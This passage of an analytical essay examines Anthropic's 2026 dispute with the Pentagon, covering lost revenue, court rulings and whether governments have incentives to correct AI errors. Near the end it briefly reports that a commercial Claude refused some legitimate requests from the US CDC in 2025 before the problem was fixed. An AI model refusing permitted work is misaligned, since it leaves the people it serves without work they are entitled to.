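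Anthropic lost some customers because of the designation. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company told the courts in March that a partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers had asked what the dispute meant for them. Anthropic expected to lose over $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts and said its total losses in 2026 could reach several billion dollars.

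Anthropic had a reason to emphasize its losses, since it was asking the courts for urgent help. Yet its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The Pentagon contracts would have been about 0.3% of the later figure. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% as of 30 September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left or cut back.

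Growth on that scale could hide a large loss, and the dispute may still do more damage. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Correction, compliance or speed

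In June the government got Anthropic to close a gap in its safeguards. But it let other models with the same capabilities stay on sale, so it was not selecting labs by how dangerous their products were. When the government partly restored Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised Anthropic's commitment to working with officials on security standards. Cooperation with the government seems to have mattered at least as much as closing the gap.

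The Pentagon penalized a refusal to comply. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that many other suppliers had never raised them. A supplier that knew of the same weaknesses and kept quiet would have avoided the dispute. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability was also one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting limits, and the competing models that would replace Claude are unpredictable too.

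Neither decision directly rewarded speed, and the June order took Anthropic's newest models off the market. However, Anthropic's very capable models gave it some protection. The Pentagon kept negotiating after announcing the ban, and officials were still discussing uses for Mythos in August.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that the military can't depend on a company that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A buyer can reasonably demand that control, and the demand is compatible with careful testing if the military does the testing itself. Giving the military that control favours correction only if it looks for faults as hard as the supplier would.

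The military has good reason to stop and correct errors, because a state needs AI that works. If a model picks the wrong target or lets an enemy into a secure network, the state that bought it bears much of the harm. The developer is therefore less likely to escape the consequences of such errors than those of a fraud against pensioners who have never heard of the lab. Over a long rivalry, a country whose AI fails in a crisis should do worse than one that took a few more months to repair its AI.

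By the same reasoning, a state has little incentive to correct errors that harm other people. If a surveillance system collects too much about innocent citizens, the agency using it may lose nothing, and the citizens may never find out. A serious fault in a military system can also last for years because wars are rare, and the officials who bought the system may prefer not to look for it.

Even a state that wants its AI corrected has to tell the supplier what went wrong. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government to fix it. But Anthropic can't see directly how the military uses Claude, so it may not learn of a failure there unless somebody reports it.
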